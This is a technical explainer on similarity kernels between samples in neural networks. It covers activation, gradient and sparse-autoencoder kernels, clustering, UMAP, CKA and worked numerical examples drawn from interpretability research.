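# Similarity kernels between samples: mapping what a neural network treats as related

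## Kernels over samples and how a kernel becomes a map

A similarity kernel is a function that takes two samples, such as images or sentences, and returns a number for how similarly a trained neural network treats them. Researchers use these kernels in interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they compute it, and in data attribution, which traces a network's behaviour back to its training data. After computing the kernel for every pair in a collection, they can sort the samples into groups or draw a map that places samples close together when the network treats them similarly.

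A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable constants, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a probability for each possible label. A sample is one input and its correct answer, such as a photograph and its label, or a stretch of text and the token (a word or fragment of a word) that comes next. The per-sample loss measures the network's error on one sample. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

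Training uses gradients to lower the sum of these losses over a training set. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity changes when that weight changes slightly. A training step moves every weight slightly against the gradient of the loss. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output.

Each sample therefore comes with several long lists of numbers, any of which could describe how the network handles it. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) discusses how to use such descriptions to interpret and map "the global structure of the data distribution as seen by a trained neural network". The first step is to choose a suitable measure of similarity between pairs of samples, which amounts to defining a kernel. One can then interpret the global structure by analysing the kernel's geometry,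 for example by clustering, and map it by drawing the points in few dimensions. The choice of kernel determines what "similar" means, but the clustering and drawing methods add effects of their own, so a reader of the finished map has to know which features come from the kernel and which from those methods.

### Feature vectors and the kernel matrix

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, define a kernel as a function k of two inputs that satisfies

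k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

Here φ is the feature map, which turns each input into a vector, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. The inner product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Evaluating k on every pair in a set of n samples gives an n-by-n table, the kernel matrix K.

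The kernel k is an activation kernel if φ(x) is the list of activations that x produces at some layer, and the tangent kernel if φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output. The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues uses the losses of a sample under many small changes to the weights. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that different kernels induce different geometries and correspond to different notions of similarity.

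A symmetric matrix K can be a kernel matrix only if it is positive semi-definite, meaning that for any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, one per sample, the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j is at least zero. Any K that comes from feature vectors meets this condition, because the sum equals the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ), which cannot be negative. (Hofmann and colleagues call the same condition "positive definite" and add "strictly" when the sum is zero only if every cᵢ is zero.) The converse also holds. Any symmetric function whose matrices are all positive semi-definite has a feature map, even if nobody has written that map down.

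The condition forces the entries of the table to be consistent with one another. Suppose three samples each have similarity 1 to themselves, and the first and second have similarity 0.9, as do the second and third. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between feature vectors, so the first and third are at most about 52 degrees apart and must have a similarity of at least 0.62. People who rate pairs of pictures by eye might give 0.9, 0.9 and 0, but no set of feature vectors can produce those three similarities.

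A kernel also doesn't show what two similar samples have in common. Rotating all the feature vectors together changes none of their inner products, so the matrix records the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but not which coordinates contributed to a high similarity score.

### Four vectors, and what normalising does to them

Four samples with two-number feature vectors illustrate most of the choices that follow. Let A = (2, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (3, 3). Each sample's similarity to itself is the squared length of its vector, so the four self-similarities are 4, 16, 1 and 18.

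| Pair | Inner product | Normalised | 1 − normalised | √(2(1 − normalised)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A, D | 6 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B, D | 12 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| C, D | 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The raw inner product is an odd measure of similarity because it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. A scores 8 with B but only 4 with itself, so by this measure A is more similar to B than to itself. D scores 12 with B and 3 with C, so it looks four times as similar to B, although it lies at 45 degrees to both. B is long, so it scores highly with any vector that points even roughly the same way.

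Normalising removes the effect. Dividing k(x, x′) by √(k(x, x)·k(x′, x′)) leaves the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, k(x, x′)² ≤ k(x, x)·k(x′, x′), keeps this value between −1 and 1. Every sample now has similarity 1 to itself, and D has similarity 0.71 to both B and C.

Normalising makes A and B indistinguishable, although they differ by a factor of two. Whether that matters depends on what length means for the features being used. With gradient features, length carries information about how much the network still gets wrong, because a sample it already predicts well has a loss gradient near zero. Normalising discards this information. It also gives a very short vector, whose direction may be mostly noise, the same weight as a long one. For a vector of length zero the quotient is undefined, and Adam and colleagues set it to 0 by convention.

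One could instead keep the lengths and measure the straight-line distance between the raw feature vectors. The squared distance is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). This gives yet another ordering. A is closer to C (distance 2.24) than to D (3.16), but its inner product is 0 with C and 6 with D. Which of the four samples count as neighbours therefore depends on the measure, even before any clustering or drawing.

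### From similarity to distance

Many clustering and drawing methods expect distances, which are small for similar samples. The obvious conversion, which Adam and colleagues use for their maps, is 1 minus the normalised kernel. However, this can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through a third point never be shorter than the direct route. The distances from A to D and from D to C are each about 0.29 and total about 0.59, while the direct distance from A to C is 1.

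*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains why. The angle between vectors is a proper distance, but 1 minus its cosine grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, and any function that curves upwards from zero in that way makes two short steps add up to less than one long one. Taking the square root removes this curvature. For two vectors x and y of length 1, *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) derives the squared straight-line distance as 1 + 1 − 2x·y = 2(1 − x·y). So √(2(1 − normalised)) is an ordinary distance between points on a sphere. In the example, the detour is now two steps of about 0.77, or 1.53 in total, and the direct route is 1.41. Neighbours stay in the same order, because doubling non-negative numbers and taking their square roots doesn't change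 which is larger.

How much the flaw matters depends on how the distances are used. Search indexes such as ball trees find neighbours quickly by using the triangle inequality to rule out whole regions, and *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) warns that they can return incomplete results when the inequality fails. If the complete table is in memory, a program can sort each row instead, and the failure doesn't affect the list of neighbours. The two conversions still assign different distances to those neighbours, so any method that turns distances into graded weights will give somewhat different results for each conversion.

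### Clusters from a graph of neighbours

A graph is a set of points with edges between some of them. A common way to build one from a similarity table is to join each sample to its k most similar samples and weight each edge by the similarity. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) lists the variants. Because one sample can be on another's list of neighbours without the reverse being true, one can keep an edge when either sample lists the other, or only when both do. One can also join all pairs within a fixed distance, or all pairs with positive similarity. Von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how the choice affects the clusters.

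Her methods require similarities of zero or more, but a normalised kernel can take values as low as −1. The simplest remedy is to set negative values to zero, but this treats samples whose features point in opposite directions as unrelated, which may discard a real finding.

Spectral clustering looks for groups that only weak edges connect. Let W be the matrix of edge weights, and let Deg be the matrix that has each sample's total edge weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = Deg − W. If one assigns a number fᵢ to every sample, then

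fᵀLf = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

which is small when strongly connected samples receive nearly equal numbers. Giving every sample the same number makes the sum zero, so that solution always exists and reveals nothing. When the graph falls into m separate pieces there are m independent solutions with value zero, and between them they mark out the pieces. When thin bridges join the pieces, the solutions with the smallest values still come close to marking them out. The algorithm therefore computes the m eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues (the m best independent assignments f), describes each sample by its m numbers in them, and hands these short descriptions to a standard clustering routine. The user has to supply m. Two common variants rescale L by the total edge weight at each sample.

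On the four example vectors, with normalised similarities as weights, the first informative eigenvector gives 1 to A, 1 to B, 0 to D and −2 to C. When set to find two clusters, the routine groups D with A and B and leaves C alone, even though D is equally similar to all three. D has two edges to A and B but only one to C, so separating C alone removes less edge weight than separating C and D together. If the collection had held a second copy of C in place of B, D would have been grouped with the two copies of C. A cluster therefore depends partly on which samples the researcher included, whatever the kernel or data set.

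### Drawing with straight projections

The oldest way to draw a kernel matrix is to place the samples on a plane so that the distances between them are preserved as closely as two dimensions allow. Kernel principal component analysis, or kernel PCA, first centres the matrix, which is equivalent to moving the mean feature vector to the origin. It then finds the direction in feature space along which the samples spread most, finds the next such direction at right angles to the first, and plots each sample by its position along the two. Classical multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances, converts the squared distances into centred inner products, and takes the leading directions of the result. If the distances came from the kernel, the two methods give the same picture.

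The normalised example vectors lie in a plane, so two dimensions reproduce them exactly. Projecting them onto a line shows the kind of information a map can lose in a larger case. The best line captures 96 per cent of the spread and puts A and B at 0.53, D at −0.19 and C at −0.88. The distance from A to C stays almost unchanged at 1.41, but the distance from A to D shrinks from 0.77 to 0.72 and the distance from D to C shrinks to 0.70.

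A projection of this sort can shorten distances but can never lengthen them. Two samples that lie far apart in a kernel PCA plot really do lie far apart in feature space, while two that lie close together may differ in some direction that the plot omits. Real feature vectors spread over hundreds of directions, and the first two often carry only a small share. Small groups then pile up on top of each other in the middle of the plot, and this is the main reason for turning to methods that give up on long distances in order to show local ones. (For these straight projections the repaired distance is the right input. A table that violates the triangle inequality matches no arrangement of points in any number of dimensions.)

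### UMAP

Adam and colleagues make their maps with Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*. The method works on a graph of nearest neighbours. Yang (2026) explains its steps in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*.

For each sample, UMAP finds the k nearest others and converts each distance d into a weight, exp(−(d − ρ)/σ). Here ρ is the distance to the sample's nearest neighbour, and UMAP sets σ separately for each sample so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Where two samples give each other different weights v and v′, UMAP combines them as v + v′ − vv′. A pair gets weight zero if neither sample is among the other's k nearest. UMAP then places the samples on the page and moves pairs with nonzero weight together and randomly drawn pairs apart, until closeness on the page matches the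 weights as well as it can.

Because each sample has its own σ, tight and loose groups can get the same weights. With k = 3, a sample in a tight group with neighbours at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 gets weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and so does a sample in a loose group with neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The tenfold difference in spread is lost before the map is drawn. This is intentional. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) explains that the "uniform" in the name refers to an assumption that the data points lie evenly spread over an underlying surface. The area of an island on a UMAP picture therefore reflects how many samples it holds more than how varied they are, so a compact island is not evidence that the network treats its members almost identically.

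Gaps between islands are weak evidence for a different reason. Every pair outside the neighbour lists has weight zero, whether the two samples are moderately dissimilar or unrelated, so the graph doesn't directly record how far apart two separate groups are. The strength of the push affects the gaps, as Islam and Fleischer (2025) show in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*. Using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, they added a small constant to the push and left the pull between neighbours as it was. The gaps widened as the constant grew, even though the data and the neighbour graph stayed the same.

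They also varied the starting positions. UMAP normally begins from an orderly layout. They measured the mismatch between repeated runs after the best possible shift, rotation and rescaling (the Procrustes distance, which is 0 for identical pictures). It averaged 0.13 when runs started from principal component analysis and 0.78 when they started from random positions. With random starts, the islands kept their shapes but landed in different places. The gap was slightly larger on a set of clothing images (0.02 against 0.72) and much smaller on a set of newsgroup posts (0.05 against 0.24). Default runs therefore agree partly because they start from similar layouts. When Islam and Fleischer strengthened the pull at long range, the layouts from random starts on the digits came closer to one another (0.49). They take this as a sign that the method favours one arrangement and often fails to reach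 it, so they do not conclude that placement is arbitrary.

Even the number of clusters on a map depends on settings. Islam and Fleischer changed one parameter of the curve that converts distance on the map into similarity, and this separated all ten digits, some of which had previously run together. They caution that such extra clusters may reflect real variety in the data or over-fragmentation.

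Yang's paper, a single-author preprint, gives these observations a common explanation. Replacing UMAP's curve for similarity on the page with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one makes the pull between neighbours add up to exactly the quantity that spectral clustering minimises on UMAP's neighbour graph, Σ vᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖², where yᵢ is the position of sample i on the page. With UMAP's own curve, the match holds only to first order, for neighbours that end up very close together. UMAP's usual starting layout is also an exact solution of a spectral problem on the same graph. On this account, the large-scale layout comes mostly from the graph's leading eigenvectors, and the later pushing and pulling adjusts it locally.

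The title overstates the result, because the proof establishes the equivalence only for the pull. The push differs mathematically from its counterpart in the theory Yang draws on, and he argues only that both stop the points from collapsing onto one another. The equivalence also assumes that neighbours are very close, which is doubtful in practice. Islam and Fleischer measured an average distance of 0.56 between neighbours in finished MNIST maps. At that distance, with their default parameters, the quantity that should be far below 1 is about 0.5, though a minority of widely separated pairs probably inflates the average.

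Still, the exact part of the result supports reading a UMAP picture as evidence of which samples are neighbours and which groups have few or no edges between them. A claim that two groups are far apart, or that one is more varied than another, needs support from the kernel matrix, where one can directly compare the average similarity within and between the groups.

### Comparing two kernel matrices

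Comparing two maps by eye is a poor way to judge whether two kernels over the same samples describe the same structure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for this, centred kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted to know whether networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar activations. Individual neurons in two networks do not correspond, so the researchers compared tables of similarities between samples.

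Let K₁ and K₂ be the two matrices over the same n samples, and let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ be the centring matrix, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. Then

HSIC(K₁, K₂) = tr(K₁HK₂H) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K₁, K₂) = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) · HSIC(K₂, K₂)).

HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries. The trace in the first line multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the results. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the centred tables, each treated as one long vector. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes it this way. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the centred tables are proportional.

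In the four-vector example, the table of raw inner products and the table of normalised ones have a CKA of 0.64. Both tables use the same features, so the disagreement comes entirely from dividing by length. Without centring, the CKA would be 0.85, because both tables hold mostly positive numbers, which alone makes them look similar.

Rotating the features or multiplying them all by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that any score unaffected by such stretching gives the same result for every full-rank set of features with at least as many dimensions as there are samples, which would make it useless for wide layers. This sensitivity means that CKA weights each direction by how much the samples spread along it. Two kernels that share a few broad divisions, such as animals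 against objects, can score close to 1 even if the nearest neighbours within each division differ, and a UMAP picture of either kernel would show those neighbours.

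## Maps from activations: ImageNet images and sparse-autoencoder features

The easiest feature vector to obtain from a trained network is the list of activations at one of its layers. To compute an activation kernel, one runs each sample x through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activation vector a(x), and takes the cosine (the normalised inner product) of each pair of vectors. The calculation doesn't use the samples' labels, so two copies of a photograph have similarity 1 even if one is labelled "cat" and the other "truck". It doesn't use the weights after the chosen layer either.

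Most networks produce several activation vectors per layer, so one also has to select or combine them. A convolutional network, a common type for images, applies the same neurons to every patch of the image and produces one vector per patch. A transformer, the design behind current language models, produces one per token. One can keep the vector from a single position, average the vectors over positions, or take each activation's largest value across positions. This choice determines whether each point on the map represents a patch, a token or a whole document.

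### The activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the activations of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won the classification task of the 2014 challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran a million randomly chosen training images through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. They then used UMAP to lay out the vectors on a plane, so each point stands for a patch of a photograph.

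A million dots are hard to read, so they placed a grid over the layout and averaged the activation vectors in each cell. They turned each average v into a picture by feature inversion, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until the activations h that it produces point in the direction of v. The quantity they maximised was

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

where the double bars denote length. This is the inner product multiplied by the n-th power of the cosine. A larger n puts more weight on direction. The atlas is the resulting grid of pictures, each of which depicts an average and not any actual photograph.

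Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. The network gives every class a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. For each activation vector and class, they multiplied every entry of the vector by the rate at which the class's logit rises with that entry, and summed the results. They call this sum the attribution to the class. It depends on the later layers, so the labels add information that is not in the layout.

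In the atlas of a layer near the middle of the network, animal heads are at the top left. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, bare ground, and then sand and water. The water cells support the classes "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", although their pictures show no animals. Other regions show text, people and fruit, with the fruit sorted mostly by colour. One can trace a path from water through beach to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues caution that they drew such paths on the flattened map and don't know how the paths run in the original space.

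Their most informative results came from comparing two classes. They selected activations by how much each was attributed to the classes, arranged them from left to right by the difference in attribution, and set their vertical positions with t-SNE, another method for drawing neighbours close together. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", they found a detector on the shark side that also supports "baseball". It seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". The network also seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks.

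They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches switched the answer to the intended class in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers picked the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise to check whether covering part of the picture was enough.

This is good evidence that InceptionV1 uses these shared detectors when it classifies. However, the atlas depended on attribution as well as on the similarity of activations. Attribution selected the activations and set the horizontal axis, and without it the atlas would not have shown which shared detectors favour one class over another. The evidence is also selective. Carter and colleagues tested one network and note that some comparisons yield no effective patch. They had also tried clustering the activations directly, with k-means and other methods,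 and kept the grid partly because they thought its pictures looked better. The boundaries between cells therefore shouldn't be read as boundaries in the network.

### Sparse autoencoders and maps of features

Individual entries of an activation vector are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, which they call a feature. This use of the word is narrower than in "feature vector".

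A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover the directions. It approximates each activation vector as

a(x) ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is a number of zero or more that measures how active feature i is. To find these numbers, the SAE multiplies a(x) − b by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result, and sets the negative ones to zero. Training lowers the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x). The penalty drives most of them to zero, so a few features have to account for each vector.

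Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, then plotted the directions dᵢ from three autoencoders, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on one UMAP. Features for Arabic script formed a cluster, and so did features for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. The smallest autoencoder had one base64 feature, and the middle one had three, which responded to letters, to digits, and to strings that decode to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

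*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The three autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A UMAP plot based on the cosine similarity of the feature vectors again placed features with related meanings close together. The larger autoencoders had many unused features. In the largest, about 65 per cent of all features were never active on a test sample of 10 million tokens.

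### From a map of features to a map of samples

Each point on these two maps is a feature, not a sample. To map samples with the same autoencoder, one can represent each sample x by the vector of its feature values fᵢ(x). The inner product of two samples' vectors, Σ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x′), is a kernel that one can normalise, cluster and draw like any other.

This kernel differs from the activation kernel even when the autoencoder's approximation is perfect. After subtracting b, the inner product of two approximated activation vectors is

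Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(x′) ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩.

The SAE kernel keeps only the terms where i = j, so it treats any two different features as unrelated, even if they are neighbours on the map of features. Suppose one sample activates only the base64 feature for letters, another activates only the one for digits, and the two features' directions have a cosine of 0.8. The approximated activations, less b, have a similarity of 0.8, but the SAE kernel gives 0. With the smallest autoencoder, both samples would activate its single base64 feature, and the SAE kernel would give 1. The number of features therefore affects which samples count as similar, even though the network and the samples stay the same.

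Each term of the SAE kernel belongs to one feature, which usually has a short description. A researcher can list the features that produced a high score, or recompute the kernel without some of them. There is no comparable way to find out what two samples share using the plain activation kernel.

### Clustering documents by their features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this property to analyse collections of text. They feed each document to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and apply an autoencoder with 65,536 features to the activations at layer 50. They keep each feature's largest value over all tokens, which gives one vector per document. For clustering, they record only whether each feature is present and measure the similarity of two documents by the Jaccard index, the number of features present in both divided by the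 number present in at least one. If one document has 40 features, another has 60 and they share 30, the index is 30/70, or 0.43. They then apply spectral clustering to the table of pairwise similarities.

The goal here is to study the documents. Llama only processes them, and other models may have written them. A map of another model's answers made this way shows how Llama represents those answers, and isn't evidence about the activations of the model that wrote them.

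In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, using only the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". For comparison, they used a dense embedding (the output of a network trained to give similar texts similar vectors) and an instruction-tuned embedding, produced with a written request to group by reasoning style.

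| Embedding | What the three clusters have in common | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time and distance; money; counting objects | 0.42, 0.94, 0.98 | −16.0, −45.9, −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time; money; counting objects | 0.52, 0.98, 0.88 | −15.0, −40.1, −21.6 |
| SAE, filtered | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct calculation | 0.75, 0.55, 0.73 | −2.4, −4.2, −4.3 |

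Accuracy is the share of a cluster's solutions that a language model assigned back to that cluster using only the cluster descriptions. The z-score measures how tight a cluster is in the dense embedding compared with a random set of documents, and a more negative value means a tighter cluster. The SAE clusters are much closer to random by this measure, so they capture a grouping that the dense embedding largely misses. They are also less clear-cut than most of the others, and in the weakest one the language model moved nearly half the solutions to a different cluster.

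The researchers' choice of features determined what these clusters would be about, so the experiment does not show that reasoning style is the main division in the data. A test with known groupings supports the filtering more directly. Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Filtered SAE vectors recovered each of the four groupings more precisely than the other embeddings, which mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic.

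Without a filter, the same method grouped film descriptions by wording, for example those that begin with "The story of", whereas the dense embedding grouped them by genre. The paper reports identical accuracies and z-scores for these two sets of clusters, presumably because of a copying error, so the only evidence for this result is the example texts and descriptions.

The method failed on tweet datasets labeled for sentiment and emotion, as did the general-purpose embeddings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might have many more features for sadness than for surprise, so clustering would separate types of sadness before it separated sadness from surprise. Feature splitting affects the SAE kernel in this way, so the autoencoder's training data can influence which distinctions stand out on a map.

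Researchers can also use the same table of documents and features to decide what to test in a model. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the responses. These responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The pattern in the training data couldn't show whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, so they tested the model on new prompts. Tulu-3 produced the phrase for multi-part problems involving a character, including some coding problems, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a sister model, never did.

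*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) describes a method for selecting training data. The method applies an autoencoder to image vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and scores each training image by the common and rare features it contains.

### Comparing models over the same samples

Activation kernels also make it possible to compare models whose neurons do not correspond, such as a language model and an image model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Its main score is the average fraction of a sample's k nearest neighbours that two models share, adopted after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, better language models shared more neighbours with image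 models. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) uses the same score to compare a language model's activations under different prompts with those of sensory encoders, which process inputs such as images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the test to a million pairs and finds that the trend weakens as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of the smaller collection but 0.001 per cent of the larger one, so the original result may reflect agreement about broad groups more than about close matches. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore treats alignment as a set of criteria of different strengths and examines how likely two independently trained models are to meet each one.

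### The choice of layer and activations the output ignores

Which samples an activation kernel treats as similar depends on the layer. In InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues found textures and simple patterns in early layers, parts such as eyes and leaves in the middle, and groups close to the final classes at the end. Sand and water were separate in a middle layer but had merged by a late layer into one concept that supported the class "sandbar". Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. That is a sensible reason to search there, but nothing in the kernel's definition makes the middle layer's similarities more faithful to the network than another layer's. A researcher can at least compute the kernel at several layers and check whether a cluster persists.

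A more basic objection is that the output may not depend on what two samples share. If a layer has two activations and the output equals the second one, samples with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their outputs are 1 and −1. Samples with activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.98 but the same output. The kernel is misleading in both cases because it weights each activation by its size rather than its effect on the output.

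Bricken and colleagues also note, for autoencoders, that patterns in activations could be patterns in the data that have passed through the first part of the network. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them. Training therefore adds structure that the text alone doesn't supply. But even a network with scrambled weights can separate samples by token, so clusters of samples that share a token are weak evidence of learning.

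Testing whether the output depends on a feature requires changing the feature. Bricken and colleagues set single features to zero or held them at high values, and the output changed as their interpretations predicted. When they replaced the layer's activations with the approximation from their 4,096-feature autoencoder, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes similar tests on Claude 3 Sonnet. With a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge held at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. With a feature for errors in code held at three times its maximum, it reported an error in correct code. These tests show that the features can affect the output, but values so far above the normal range give weaker evidence about whether the ordinary differences between samples, which determine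 a map, have any effect.

The main argument for activation kernels is that they are practical to compute, since each sample needs only one partial run of the network and no gradients. A gradient with respect to all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion entries, while an activation vector at one of its layers has 8,192. A complete activation atlas took between several minutes and several hours to make, and 100,000 activations were often enough. Autoencoders take a lot of additional compute to train, but one trained autoencoder can serve many collections of text. Because activation kernels need no labels, they also work on documents that have no correct answer. Researchers can use them to find candidate groups with little compute, then test those groups by changing the input, as in the baseball example, or by changing the activations themselves.

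## Similarity of output gradients: misaligned building maps

Activation kernels compare what a network computes on two samples. A kernel can also compare how the network's outputs on those samples depend on its weights. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues derived a kernel of this kind in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021, first presented in 2019) to explain why a network had learned to align building outlines with photographs more accurately than the outlines in its own training data were aligned.

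### Learning from misaligned outlines

Girard, Charpiat and Tarabalka ran the original experiment in *Noisy Supervision for Correcting Misaligned Cadaster Maps Without Perfect Ground Truth Data* (2019). They used 386 aerial photographs of 16 cities and building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. Some outlines fitted their buildings and others were off by up to 30 pixels. The researchers distorted the outlines by known random amounts and trained a network to predict each displacement. This procedure treats the original outlines as correct, so any error in them becomes an error in the labels.

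Charpiat and colleagues then used the trained network to correct the original outlines, trained a new network on the corrected ones, and repeated this for three rounds. To measure the result, they aligned 771 buildings by hand in one photograph of Bloomington, chosen for its severe misalignment. They report that the median error there fell from 18 pixels (about 5.4 metres on the ground) to 3.5 pixels (about 1 metre). They consider this the best achievable score, because many outlines are too coarse to fit their buildings exactly.

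Girard and colleagues tested whether the training had relied on correctly aligned outlines by displacing every outline at random by up to 16 more pixels, which left almost none well aligned. The final result was nearly as good, although it took a third round. They suggest that the errors average out. Suppose the same input appears n times in the training set, each time with a different error in its label. The network can give only one answer for all n copies, and the answer with the lowest squared error is the average label. If the errors are independent and have mean zero, averaging divides the typical error by √n, so a hundred copies reduce it to a tenth.

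However, real photographs don't contain a hundred identical patches, so the averaging has to be over patches that the network treats as similar. Charpiat and colleagues needed a way to measure that similarity.

### From a weight change to a kernel

Comparing outputs would not be enough, since a network can reach the same output for different reasons. Charpiat and colleagues ask how much a training step that changes the output at x also changes the output at x′. Take a network with a single output f(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. A small weight change δ changes the output at x by approximately g(x)·δ. Any part of δ at right angles to g(x) has no effect on this output, so the smallest change that raises it by a small amount ε is

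δ = ε g(x) / ‖g(x)‖².

The same weight change moves the output at x′ by

g(x′)·δ = ε · g(x)·g(x′) / ‖g(x)‖².

If the fraction on the right is 1, this step changes the outputs at x and x′ by the same amount. If it is 0, the step changes the output at x but not at x′.

The fraction is not symmetric. Suppose the two gradients are (2, 0) and (3, 3), the vectors of samples A and D in the opening section. Raising A's output by one small unit raises D's by 6/4 = 1.5 units, but raising D's output by the same amount raises A's by only 6/18 = 0.33. Dropping the denominator gives a symmetric function, g(x)·g(x′), which is the tangent kernel. The normalised kernel is 0.71 here, and its square is the product of the two one-way influences, 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.5.

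The name comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, where mathematicians call the same object the neural tangent kernel. Charpiat and colleagues compute it for an ordinary network at its trained weights.

### A weighted activation kernel

The tangent kernel is closely related to the activation kernel. In a network without shared weights, each weight carries one activation aᵢ into one neuron j. The derivative of the output with respect to that weight is aᵢ(x)sⱼ(x), where sⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the total input to neuron j. Summing over all the weights gives

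g(x)·g(x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′), with λᵢ(x, x′) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) sⱼ(x′),

where j runs over the neurons that receive activation i. (A bias, the constant added to a neuron's input, counts as a weight on an activation that always equals 1.) The tangent kernel is therefore an activation kernel over all layers at once, and the importance of each activation depends on the pair of samples. Researchers who combine activations from several layers directly have to choose how much each layer counts. Here the derivatives determine it.

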